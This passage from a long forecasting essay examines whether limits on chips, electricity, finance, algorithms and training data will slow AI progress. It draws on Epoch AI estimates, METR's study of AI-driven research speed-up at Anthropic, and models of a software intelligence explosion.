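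Measured directly, the total is 4.2-fold a year. The three parts multiply to a little less because the records for some models are incomplete.

Growth of 1.41-fold a year means doubling every two years, the pace of Moore's law. The trend that Moravec and Kurzweil extended would have made training runs 11 times larger in seven years, but they became about 22,000 times larger. Even the 11-fold gain isn't all due to smaller transistors, since designers also added specialised circuits and used numbers with fewer bits. Most of the remaining growth in training runs came from spending on more chips and more time on them.

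Longer runs will probably stop contributing first. Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, and that leading developers will reach that length around 2027. A simple calculation shows why there is a limit. Suppose a company wants the best possible model by a fixed date. If it starts later, it has less time to train but can use better chips, better methods and a larger budget. If these improve together at a continuous rate g, a run of T years produces a result proportional to

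T × e^(−gT)

This is largest when T = 1/g, so the best length is nine months if the inputs improve 3.8-fold a year. If they improved only twofold a year, it would be 17 months. The limit would therefore loosen somewhat if other progress slowed.

Without longer runs, growth of 4.2-fold a year falls to about 2.7-fold, unless companies add chips faster. They can do this for a while by taking a larger share of the world's supply. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that the world's capacity grew 2.6-fold in the past year, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together held only 20–30% of it in 2025. If all three kept growing fourfold a year while the total grew 2.6-fold, their share would rise from a quarter to all of the supply in a little over three years, by late 2028. Other buyers will still want chips,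 so the three companies' growth will have to slow before then.

The supply of AI computing power is already growing more slowly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, but Epoch AI finds that it has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Growth shows some signs of slowing further, though this may just be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

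### Bigger projects take longer

Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued in 2025 that growth in computing power would slow because each increase in scale requires kinds of construction that take longer.

| What a company has to do | Approximate investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
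| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. Investors are unlikely to commit a thousand times as much money at once, so they invest in stages and check the returns before continuing. As the stages get longer, growth slows. Edelman and Ho calculated that OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar stock of computing equipment around 2030 if growth continued at the same rate, but around 2035 if lead times lengthened as they expected.

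The mechanism is convincing, but the size of the delay is much less certain. They assumed that OpenAI's stock of compute was growing 2.2-fold a year, but its spending on compute has since been growing threefold a year. They also expected Hyperion, a huge Meta data centre, in late 2029 or 2030. By June 2026, Epoch AI expected it to have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s, a standard Nvidia chip, by January 2028. Competing companies have evidently found ways to build faster. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, whereas a project of that size typically takes one to two years.

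The June data contains some evidence of a slowdown. The record for computing power at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, and Colossus 2 was due to raise it to 1.1 million H100 equivalents in July 2026. No known project would beat that until October 2027, when a Google site was due to reach 2 million. At the old pace, the record would have more than quadrupled in those 15 months. With Hyperion included, the record would double about every ten months from July 2026 to January 2028. Epoch AI finds these projects through satellite images and permits, so it may have missed some that had barely started. Companies can also train one model across several sites, which makes the single-site record less important.

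### Memory and electricity

A fast chip is of little use if data reaches it slowly. High-bandwidth memory, which sits next to the processor, rose from 52% of the cost of AI chip components in early 2024 to 63% by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Memory may therefore limit production even when factories can make enough processors. Supply can still rise quickly, though. Google's chip supplier Broadcom doubled the computing power of its AI chip shipments in one quarter of 2026, to 2 million H100 equivalents.

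Rental prices suggest that demand for computing power has recently grown faster than supply. Prices used to fall about 30% a year, but Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that they rose 30% in four months in early 2026. This could be a blip, but it fits Epoch AI's estimate in May that demand for AI output was growing much faster than the capacity to produce it.

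Electricity could become a tighter limit. OpenAI tripled its data-centre power in both 2024 and 2025 to get roughly fourfold growth in computing, so efficiency improved by only about a third each year. AI worldwide now draws tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If it drew 20 gigawatts in mid-2026, and each year computing capacity grows 2.6-fold and efficiency improves by a third, AI will need about 150 gigawatts by mid-2029. McKinsey projects 156 gigawatts for data centres in 2030, according to The Information, so the trend would reach about that level roughly a year earlier.

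A company can wait for a grid connection or build its own power plant, but the largest American plants have taken two to six years to build. This delay matters much more than the price of electricity. A one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and only $0.9 billion a year to operate, so doubling the price of power would add little to the total cost. A year without power would leave billions of dollars' worth of chips idle.

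### Who pays

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan up to $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to company figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). They spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Bloomberg counted more than $3 trillion of future commitments by these four companies and Oracle, as The Next Web reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026). These commitments make a sudden stop in spending unlikely in the next two years, but they cover more than new chips, including leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI.

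Spending by the four companies is growing about 1.8-fold a year. At that rate, they would spend $7.8 trillion in 2030, more than 5% of world output. In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by the five companies would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. They would then have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings.

People disagree about whether financing is a bottleneck yet. The Information describes capital, rather than compute, as the main bottleneck, and notes that 156 gigawatts could require nearly $7 trillion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic's construction plans to argue that finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Anthropic's spending on compute supports this view for now, having risen from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

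*Slowdown After 2028* forecasts that funding can't sustain the current pace of growth in training compute beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success. Without that success, repeating this decade's growth would take until about 2050. Epoch AI's figures similarly imply that five years of recent growth would take 21 years if budgets and run lengths stopped growing and only chips improved, at 1.41-fold a year.

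The condition about commercial success makes this forecast hard to use against an early date for AGI. If AI becomes good enough to replace many workers, it will probably earn enough to pay for more chips. The forecast is a much better argument against predictions of AGI in the late 2030s that assume compute will keep growing at its present rate until then.

### Physical limits are decades away

Physics sets a minimum energy for ordinary computing. In 1961 Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Anthropic's largest data centre, at New Carlisle, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and a power capacity of 1.1 gigawatts. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for each H100, that comes to 1.6 × 10⁻¹² joules per FLOP. If each FLOP involves erasing a thousand bits, a rough guess, the data centre uses about 500,000 times the minimum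 energy.

At an improvement of a third a year, chips would take about 46 years to close that gap. Practical circuits will probably stop well short of Landauer's limit, but even if the practical limit is a thousand times higher, more than 20 years of improvement remain. Forecasts for 2027 or 2035 therefore don't depend on Landauer's limit.

Engineering limits are closer. Longterm Wiki's *Data movement bottlenecks to large-scale model training* summarises an Epoch AI paper finding that training runs above about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP become inefficient on existing hardware, because moving data takes longer than the arithmetic. That is 40 times the compute used to train Grok 4, and at fivefold growth a year, training runs would go from Grok 4's size to this limit in a little over two years. But faster connections between chips would raise the limit, and companies have a strong reason to develop them.

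The end of Moore's law would also slow AI progress only modestly. Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* reports OpenAI's 2020 finding that ten times the compute lowers a model's prediction error by about 11%. If compute kept growing 4.2-fold a year for five more years, the error would fall by 30%. If chips stopped improving but companies kept adding them at the same rate and lengthening training runs, it would fall by 24%.

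### Thirteen times cheaper each year

Hardware accounts for even less of the fall in the cost of using AI. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill fell 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

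Roodman and Bye found that this decline was six times faster than the decline in the price of compute, meaning that compute would take six years to fall in price as much as AI did in one. The price of compute therefore fell about 1.5-fold a year. The remaining factor of about 8.5 a year came from everything else, including better algorithms, smaller models and competition between companies.

Algorithmic progress doesn't account for all of the 8.5-fold decline. After a model first reaches a given test score, the cost of achieving that score initially falls 75-fold a year, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. Companies may also sell below cost, using investors' money. Other estimates vary widely with the test. *The Price of Progress*, a 2025 paper, cites earlier studies that found declines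 of about threefold to 1,000-fold a year.

The price of compute also understates what hardware contributes. Epoch AI calculates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, because agents also benefit from better memory and better connections between chips.

Still, if chips stopped getting cheaper tomorrow, the cost of today's AI would probably keep falling quickly for some time. That would let more people use the abilities AI already has. But a company trying to reach a new level of ability may need a larger training run, and the experiments that lead to better algorithms also need chips.

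### What happens if growth halves

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model of that problem. Better algorithms come from experiments, and experiments take compute, so slower growth in compute eventually slows algorithms as well. In the long run,

growth of time horizon = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Growth rates here are continuous. ε measures how strongly a model's time horizon responds to training compute when the algorithms stay the same. Whitfill and colleagues estimated it at 0.454 from two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, so ten times the compute multiplies the horizon by 2.8. The ratio λ/β measures how much algorithmic progress a given growth in experimental compute produces, and they cite an estimate of 0.95 for OpenAI.

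If ε and λ/β stay constant, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of time horizons. Human researchers could keep improving algorithms with fewer chips, but allowing for this only reduces the drop from 50% to about 45%. Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's spending plans, in which growth slows from about 2028. The slowdown delayed the forecast date for a one-month horizon at 50% success from 2029 to 2033, and the date for 80% success by seven years.

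Those dates already look too late, because they come from the old seven-month doubling time. At the recent pace, a one-month horizon is due around mid-2027. The table uses the newer trend to recalculate the effect of halving the growth rate of compute, and gives dates for tasks that take a person a year. It again assumes that the 50% horizon was 40 hours in November 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, or every 7.2 months once the growth rate halves. If compute grows fivefold a year, halving the continuous rate reduces that to 2.2-fold, which is close to the present growth in chip supply.

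| Success rate | Growth continues | Halves in January 2028 | Halves immediately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | July 2028 | February 2029 | April 2030 |
| 80% | April 2029 | July 2030 | August 2031 |
| 95% | January 2030 | January 2032 | March 2033 |

A slowdown in 2028 delays the first date by only seven months but the last by two years, because more of the doublings required for later milestones are still to come. A forecast for 2035 therefore depends heavily on whether chip supply can keep growing, while the forecasts of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 hardly do, since companies have already ordered or built most of the hardware they will use by then.

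The model may exaggerate the delay. With compute growing 4.2-fold a year, its formula gives a doubling time of about seven months, which closely matches METR's original trend. To explain a doubling time of 3.6 months, compute would have to grow about 14-fold a year. Anthropic's spending is growing only fourfold a year, which buys at most about sixfold more computing power. So something other than compute has probably sped up progress since 2024, and that factor might continue through a hardware slowdown. Whitfill and colleagues also rule out a software intelligence explosion by assuming that extra research labour can't make up for a lack of compute.

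The delay could also be longer than estimated. The results for the two model families flatten slightly at the top, and when Whitfill and colleagues allowed for this, the delay to a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven. AI systems have since reached roughly that horizon, so the seven-year estimate is harder to believe than it was in 2025.

### How to recognise a hardware limit

If growth in chip sales slows between 2027 and 2030, the cause could be that hardware is holding AI back or that customers have lost interest. The rental price of existing chips would help distinguish the two. If an H100 costs more to rent each year while sales growth falls, companies want computing power that they can't get. If rental prices fall too, demand has weakened.

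Progress in AI would also have to slow. Suppose the growth of new capacity falls from 2.5-fold to 1.5-fold a year in 2028, and the leading companies' compute slows in proportion. Whitfill and colleagues' proposed rule implies that the doubling time of the 50% horizon should then rise from 3.6 months to about eight, after a lag for training new models. If rents were rising and the doubling time lengthened like this within a year or so, hardware would be the most likely cause. If horizons kept doubling every four months, AI companies would have found a way to make progress without many more chips.

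## Algorithms: can AI research speed itself up without more chips?

In a software intelligence explosion, better algorithms let an AI company run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, on a fixed stock of chips, and these researchers find better algorithms in turn. This loop doesn't require new factories or power plants, so if it works, it is probably the fastest route from a Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligence. It could still stall because good ideas get harder to find or because testing them takes chips the company doesn't have.

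### How fast the ideas run out

Forecasters summarise the returns to research effort in one number, r. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Software efficiency is the amount of AI work a given stock of chips can do. If researchers have done 1,000 years of work in a field, and another 1,000 would double efficiency twice, r is 2.

Let S be software efficiency and E the total effort so far, both starting at 1. Then S = Eʳ. When the researchers are themselves software on a fixed stock of chips, S also sets how fast effort accumulates, so in suitable units dE/dt = S. The growth rate of software is then

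(1/S) × dS/dt = r × S^(1 − 1/r)

With r above 1, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as software improves. With r below 1, growth slows down.

Suppose AI researchers at their present speed would need 12 months to do as much research as has been done so far. Each round of research doubles the total effort, and better software arrives only at the end of a round. The second round takes twice as much work as the first, and the third takes four times as much, but better software may speed up the researchers enough to make each round shorter than the last.

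| | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Round 2 | 6 months | 12 months | 17 months |
| Round 3 | 3 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Software efficiency after three rounds | 64-fold | 8-fold | 2.8-fold |

With r = 2, all later rounds, however many, would fit into three more months. With r = 0.5, software keeps improving, but each round is longer than the last. If r is only just above 1, progress speeds up gradually. At r = 1.2, the first three rounds take 12, 10.4 and 9.1 months, and the rounds take almost eight years to shrink to nothing.

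*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, sets out the growth model behind many such calculations. Doubling the number of researchers working at once less than doubles their output, because they duplicate each other's work. Each discovery also leaves fewer easy ones to make. The model represents duplication with an exponent λ and depletion with an exponent β, and r is λ/β. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker used the same ratio in their model of compute slowdowns, where they cited an estimate of 0.95 for OpenAI. That is just below the threshold, and the true value could be above it if the estimate is off by 10%.

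### A floor under each round

In the r = 2 column, software efficiency becomes infinite after 24 months. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that this kind of growth is harder to get than the usual equations suggest. Those equations make the speed of improvement proportional to some power of capability, so any power above 1 leads to infinity in finite time. But growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite. If capability A improves at a rate proportional to A × log A, for example, it grows as an exponential of an exponential. This could happen if A counts AI researchers and each one benefits slightly from the others' findings.

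The paper's main result is that growth can become infinite in finite time only if the generation time, which is how long one trip around the loop takes, shrinks rapidly towards zero. If every round takes at least a month, at most twelve fit into a year, and twelve finite gains can't add up to an infinite one. Even if each monthly round squared an AI's capability, from 10 to 100 to 10,000 and so on, the figure after a year would have 4,097 digits and still be finite.

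A fixed turnaround time therefore rules out the mathematical singularity, but as with Solomonoff's series, progress can still become very fast. The speed depends on the length of the wait. If each round in the r = 2 column also needs one month of training and testing, the rounds take 13, 7, 4 and 2½ months, approaching one month. Software then improves fourfold a month, or 17-million-fold a year, until a shortage of ideas or a physical limit slows it. With a six-month wait, the pace settles at 16-fold a year.

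Nobody knows how short a useful round of improvement could be. A full training run for a leading model takes months, but developers can give an existing model better tools or some extra training within days or weeks. A loop of such small changes could run quickly, though developers might soon run out of useful changes to make without training a new model.

### Experiments need chips

Another weakness of the equation for r is that it counts only researchers. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that research needs both researchers to come up with ideas and chips to test them, so adding only one helps little. If AI multiplies the researchers while the number of chips stays fixed, the speedup depends on how far labour can replace compute.

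Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs shifts when their relative price changes by 1%. If labour L and research compute C matter equally at the start, then

effort = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The table shows how much faster research goes when labour grows and the chips don't.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
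|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 35 times | no ceiling |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | no ceiling |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0 | no gain | no gain | no gain |

The row for 0.5 is Amdahl's law for a team that spends half its time waiting.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their basic model gave about 2.58, which would mean that labour could easily replace compute. Their other model gave a value close to zero. It allowed for the growing size of leading AI systems, since an experiment may have to be nearly as large as the system it is meant to improve. These estimates are at opposite ends of the table, and ten years of data from four companies don't show which is right. The data also don't cover the case that matters here,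 in which a company has ten times more labour than its chips can keep busy.

Many forecasters use a value of σ near 1. Tadepalli uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With fixed chips, doubling the labour then multiplies progress by only 1.46. The threshold that r must exceed for an explosion rises to 1/0.55, or about 1.8, so the estimate of 0.95 for OpenAI is no longer close to it.

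Better algorithms can lower the threshold for r again. If a new method trains a model of a given ability with half the compute, researchers can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. If such experiments are good enough, the effect is the same as if the number of chips grew along with the number of researchers, and the threshold returns to 1. But it stays above 1 if researchers always need experiments at the size of the latest model.

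Bob McGrew's complaint that a shortage of physical resources holds back discovery is stronger the more efficiently companies already use their chips. Suppose bugs, idle time and badly chosen tests waste 60% of a company's research compute. AI researchers who eliminated all the waste could run 2.5 times as many useful experiments on the same chips. That would be a large gain, but the company could make it only once. Further gains on those chips would require experiments that yield more information per unit of compute, and it is unclear how much even a very good researcher could improve that.

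### Methods that pay off only at scale

Some algorithms help large models much more than small ones. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, warns that progress could be much slower than expected if many important algorithms work this way. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers couldn't train the larger models that benefit most from them. They might also reject a good idea because it looked useless in a small test.

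This is also a reason to distrust past estimates of r. Developers found their best methods while training runs were growing four- or fivefold a year. If some of those methods worked only because the runs were larger, part of the apparent return on research effort came from hardware, and r with a fixed supply of chips is lower than the historical figure.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best evidence on whether AI research is already speeding itself up comes from METR's study of Anthropic, from which the AI Futures Project took its 1.7-fold speed-up. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that they interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI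 use. The data covered unreleased models, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR neither requested nor received access to try them.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

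The estimate of 1.9 has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but this covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no speed-up, to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The estimate was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

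METR also had to judge how much of the change came from AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. By October 2026, it guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. That share implies a speed-up from AI of about 1.7 if the overall pace is 1.9, but only about 1.3 if the pace is 1.4.

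The interviews make it easy to believe that AI has some effect. One researcher said that coding an idea used to take a day or two, so some experiments never got done, but that with AI's help, staff now tried far more ideas. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI contributed, however, and another researcher named hiring as probably the biggest factor. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though staff saw "signs of life".

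Readers can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers go faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which an outsider would need to estimate r. METR took no payment, and it disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. It also admitted that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies.

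Anthropic's safety policy uses the factor of two as a threshold for dramatic acceleration by AI. In August the company said publicly that AI was not yet speeding up its research by that much. Its private report gave a central estimate just under two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the early-warning threshold, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

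### Other ways to double the pace

In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of short posts, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may simply have caught up with something OpenAI did earlier. Nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's scores on the public index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which learn through large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's scores didn't show a similar change until late 2025. Each company sped up once, and nobody credited coding agents for OpenAI's speedup, because agents weren't good enough then.

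This explanation fits the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers, since OpenAI's jump came early enough to raise most of METR's baseline period. It also fits METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025. It is incomplete if METR is right about October 2026, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for that judgement.

Tadepalli suspects that growth in the compute used for research experiments explains part of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth only in the compute used for training. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to give them more chips to test their extra ideas. Accounting for this, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. In Greenblatt's model, doubling both labour and research compute doubles progress, and labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Taking 55% of METR's 80% gives 44%.

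Tadepalli's point matters more for a software intelligence explosion than for the date of a Superhuman AI Researcher. A company with growing budgets can keep adding research chips through 2027, so the date depends little on which input produced the speed-up. But if the speed-up needed those chips, it is weak evidence about what would happen with a fixed number of chips.

### From a doubling to superintelligence within a year

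Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, takes the doubling as evidence of a much larger underlying change. She works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the redacted material. Her argument has three steps.

1. Capability depends on training compute as well as algorithms, and training compute has not sped up. If algorithms normally supply half to two-thirds of progress, they have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. Allowing for uncertainty, she uses 2 to 3 times.
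2. Better algorithms need both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour has sped up, its speed-up has to be the square of 2 to 3, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner, so labour has to keep speeding up just to maintain the new pace. That brings the present figure to perhaps 10 times.

It is as if each researcher had ten days for every day that passes in the outside world. She writes that if this compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

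The tenfold figure depends on assumed weights rather than measurement. Under the same weights, if algorithms supply half of normal progress, doubling the old pace takes 9 times the labour and quadrupling it takes 49 times, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. Whether AI can supply that much labour depends on how quickly better models become better researchers. Cotra finds some support in informal polls in which Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster, but METR treated those polls as very loose evidence.

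The evidence that labour has sped up is somewhat firmer. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) argues that under standard economic models this implies each researcher's output more than doubled, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. In a simple version, where coding has a weight of one-third in research output and nothing else changes, eight times the code gives only 8^(1/3), or two, times the output. Not all of Kwa's colleagues accept his assumptions. Code quality is also a concern, since METR's *Notes* report that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass a standard benchmark's tests.

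### Is AI research like mathematics?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, reaches a similar forecast mostly from different arguments. Earlier in 2026 he thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

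AI's progress in mathematics changed his mind. AI went from struggling with school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in 2026, largely through persistence and by connecting ideas from neighbouring fields. Toby Ord objects that there is little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or founding new areas of mathematics. Patel replies that AI research needs this less, because mathematicians want understanding, while AI companies mainly want a recipe that makes training cheaper or models smarter, even if nobody can explain it.

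His example is the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Researchers published it in 2017, but its main ingredient, a method called attention, was already in use. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks somebody could have invented it two years earlier. An AI that kept trying combinations of known ideas might find many similar inventions.

Patel is probably right that AI researchers can go a long way without deep theory. But the comparison with mathematics is weaker when it comes to the computation needed to test ideas. A computer can check a finished proof with certainty and little computation, so mathematicians' AI systems can make a huge number of failed attempts. To check whether a new architecture beats the transformer, somebody has to train models with it, perhaps large ones. A large number of new ideas would therefore have to wait for chips, unless AI were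 also very good at guessing which ones were worth testing.

Patel also cites Anthropic's figures for the share of its AI research that Claude models "led", which rose from less than 1% in February to just over a quarter in August. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Benjamin Todd extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, and that near-full automation is plausible by the end of that year. Anthropic reports that its staff feel 12 times faster and merge 8 times as much code, but METR estimates that progress is only 2 times faster. That gap is about what Narayanan would predict, since he warns against confusing delegated tasks with faster progress. His distinction explains why the gains are smaller than they feel, but doubling the rate of progress is still a large gain.

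### A loop five to ten times too weak

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), Ramez Naam accepts that AI is helping to improve AI, but calculates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. In terms of Yudkowsky's reactor, this means roughly that each unit of progress would lead to only 0.1 to 0.2 units of further progress. At 0.2, the series 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + … adds up to 1.25, so AI would raise the pace of research by 25%. At 0.1, the increase would be about 11%.

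Naam published this in late September, nearly six weeks before METR's report, and part of his case was that nobody could see progress running away. A speed-up of 1.7 is well above what a loop as weak as the one he describes would produce. In the same simple series, a speed-up that large requires each unit of progress to produce about 0.4 further units, which would make the loop 2.4 times too weak for runaway progress. With the lower speed-up of 1.3, the loop is about four times too weak. Taken at face value, then, METR's findings make the gap smaller than Naam estimated but don't close it. They also describe the loop at only one point in time, and it is getting stronger as models improve. Naam also warns that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

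He was not alone in expecting less. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

Tom Davidson's reading is the most careful, because he asks which step in the loop the new evidence supports. Better models clearly produce more research labour than he had thought. More labour also seems to have kept producing more progress, which he takes to rule out the strictest views on compute, where extra labour achieves almost nothing. He still finds it plausible that compute will become a bottleneck a little later. He thinks full automation is closer than he had believed, but he is much less sure that an explosion would follow, and writes that it "still could go either way."

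Davidson's second conclusion assumes that research compute has not sped up along with labour. If Tadepalli is right that it has, even a fairly strict view of the compute bottleneck could still be correct. METR found no upcoming obstacle, but *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR looked about a year ahead. Anthropic's stock of chips will keep growing during that year, so METR's finding is weak evidence that there would be no bottleneck if the stock stopped growing.

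Much of the practical danger doesn't depend on whether AI research can speed itself up without more chips. Even without a self-sustaining feedback loop, Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster, which he thinks is more than people can handle. At three times the usual pace, a decade of progress would take three years and four months.

### Measurements that would settle it

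Anthropic could resolve the disagreement with Tadepalli by publishing its quarterly research compute separately from its training compute. In Greenblatt's model, doubling research compute alone makes progress 1.37 times faster. If research compute grew no faster than before, AI labour deserves most of the credit METR gave it. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Bot Mutiny reports that the company dropped this check midway.

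A controlled experiment would measure the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute more directly than ten years of company accounts. A company could give comparable research teams the same AI agents but give half of the teams only half as many chips. If the teams with fewer chips made nearly half as much progress as the others, labour would be a poor replacement for compute. If they kept up by choosing better experiments, a software intelligence explosion would look much more likely. The company could also find out how many methods depend on scale by recording how many improvements found in small models still worked in full-size ones.

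Benchmark scores in 2027 will help test nostalgebraist's explanation. If Anthropic merely adopted a better training method, its AECI score should keep rising at about the present rate. If AI is driving the acceleration, the rate should increase, since the AI doing the research keeps getting better. A steady rate wouldn't rule out a contribution from AI, because its growing help might only be offsetting the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas, but it would be strong evidence against an extrapolation to superintelligence within a year.

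The length of each round is the easiest thing to observe from inside a company. Brinsa notes that METR saw when each model became available to most Anthropic employees, including models the company never released. If the intervals between those dates shrink from one generation to the next while the gains stay as large, the loop is behaving as it would with r above the threshold. If the intervals level off at two or three months and each model improves on the last by about the same factor, AI research will be very fast but will have stopped accelerating.

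## Data: can AI learn what people have not already written down?

A large language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of human writing, so most of what it learns is what people knew and wrote down. Even with more chips, that collection is finite and can't contain a proof that nobody has found or the result of an experiment that nobody has run.

### The stock of human text

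Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of ML data?*, estimated the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens and expected training runs to use it up before 2026. A token is a piece of text averaging four-fifths of an English word. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, raised the estimate to about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They did so after other researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages can work better than books and scientific papers, and that a model can train on the same text several times without much loss.

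The stock grew thirtyfold, but the expected date moved only from 2024 to 2028 because training sets were growing so fast. The 80% interval ran from 2026 to 2032.

If developers divide compute efficiently between model size and text, 300 trillion tokens are enough for a training run of about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is 100 times the compute used to train Grok 4, an increase that would take a little under three years at fivefold growth a year. Developers often train smaller models on more text, because small models are cheaper to run. If they use five times the efficient amount, the stock of text lasts until 2027. Developers can also enlarge models without adding text, but Villalobos and colleagues expect the benefit to level off after compute grows about another hundredfold.

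The first predicted date for running out of data has passed, and AI progress has sped up. This is only weak evidence against the forecasters, who in 2022 gave just a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training runs by 2040. In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Tom Davidson thinks the shortage has already reduced the gains from training on more text. Progress kept up in 2025 because developers found other methods, mainly reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts.

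### Making new data by trial and checking

The method works roughly like this.

1. Developers collect problems whose answers a computer can check, such as programs that have to pass a set of tests.
2. The model attempts each problem many times, varying its approach.
3. The checker marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
4. Training adjusts the model so that the steps in its successful attempts become more likely.
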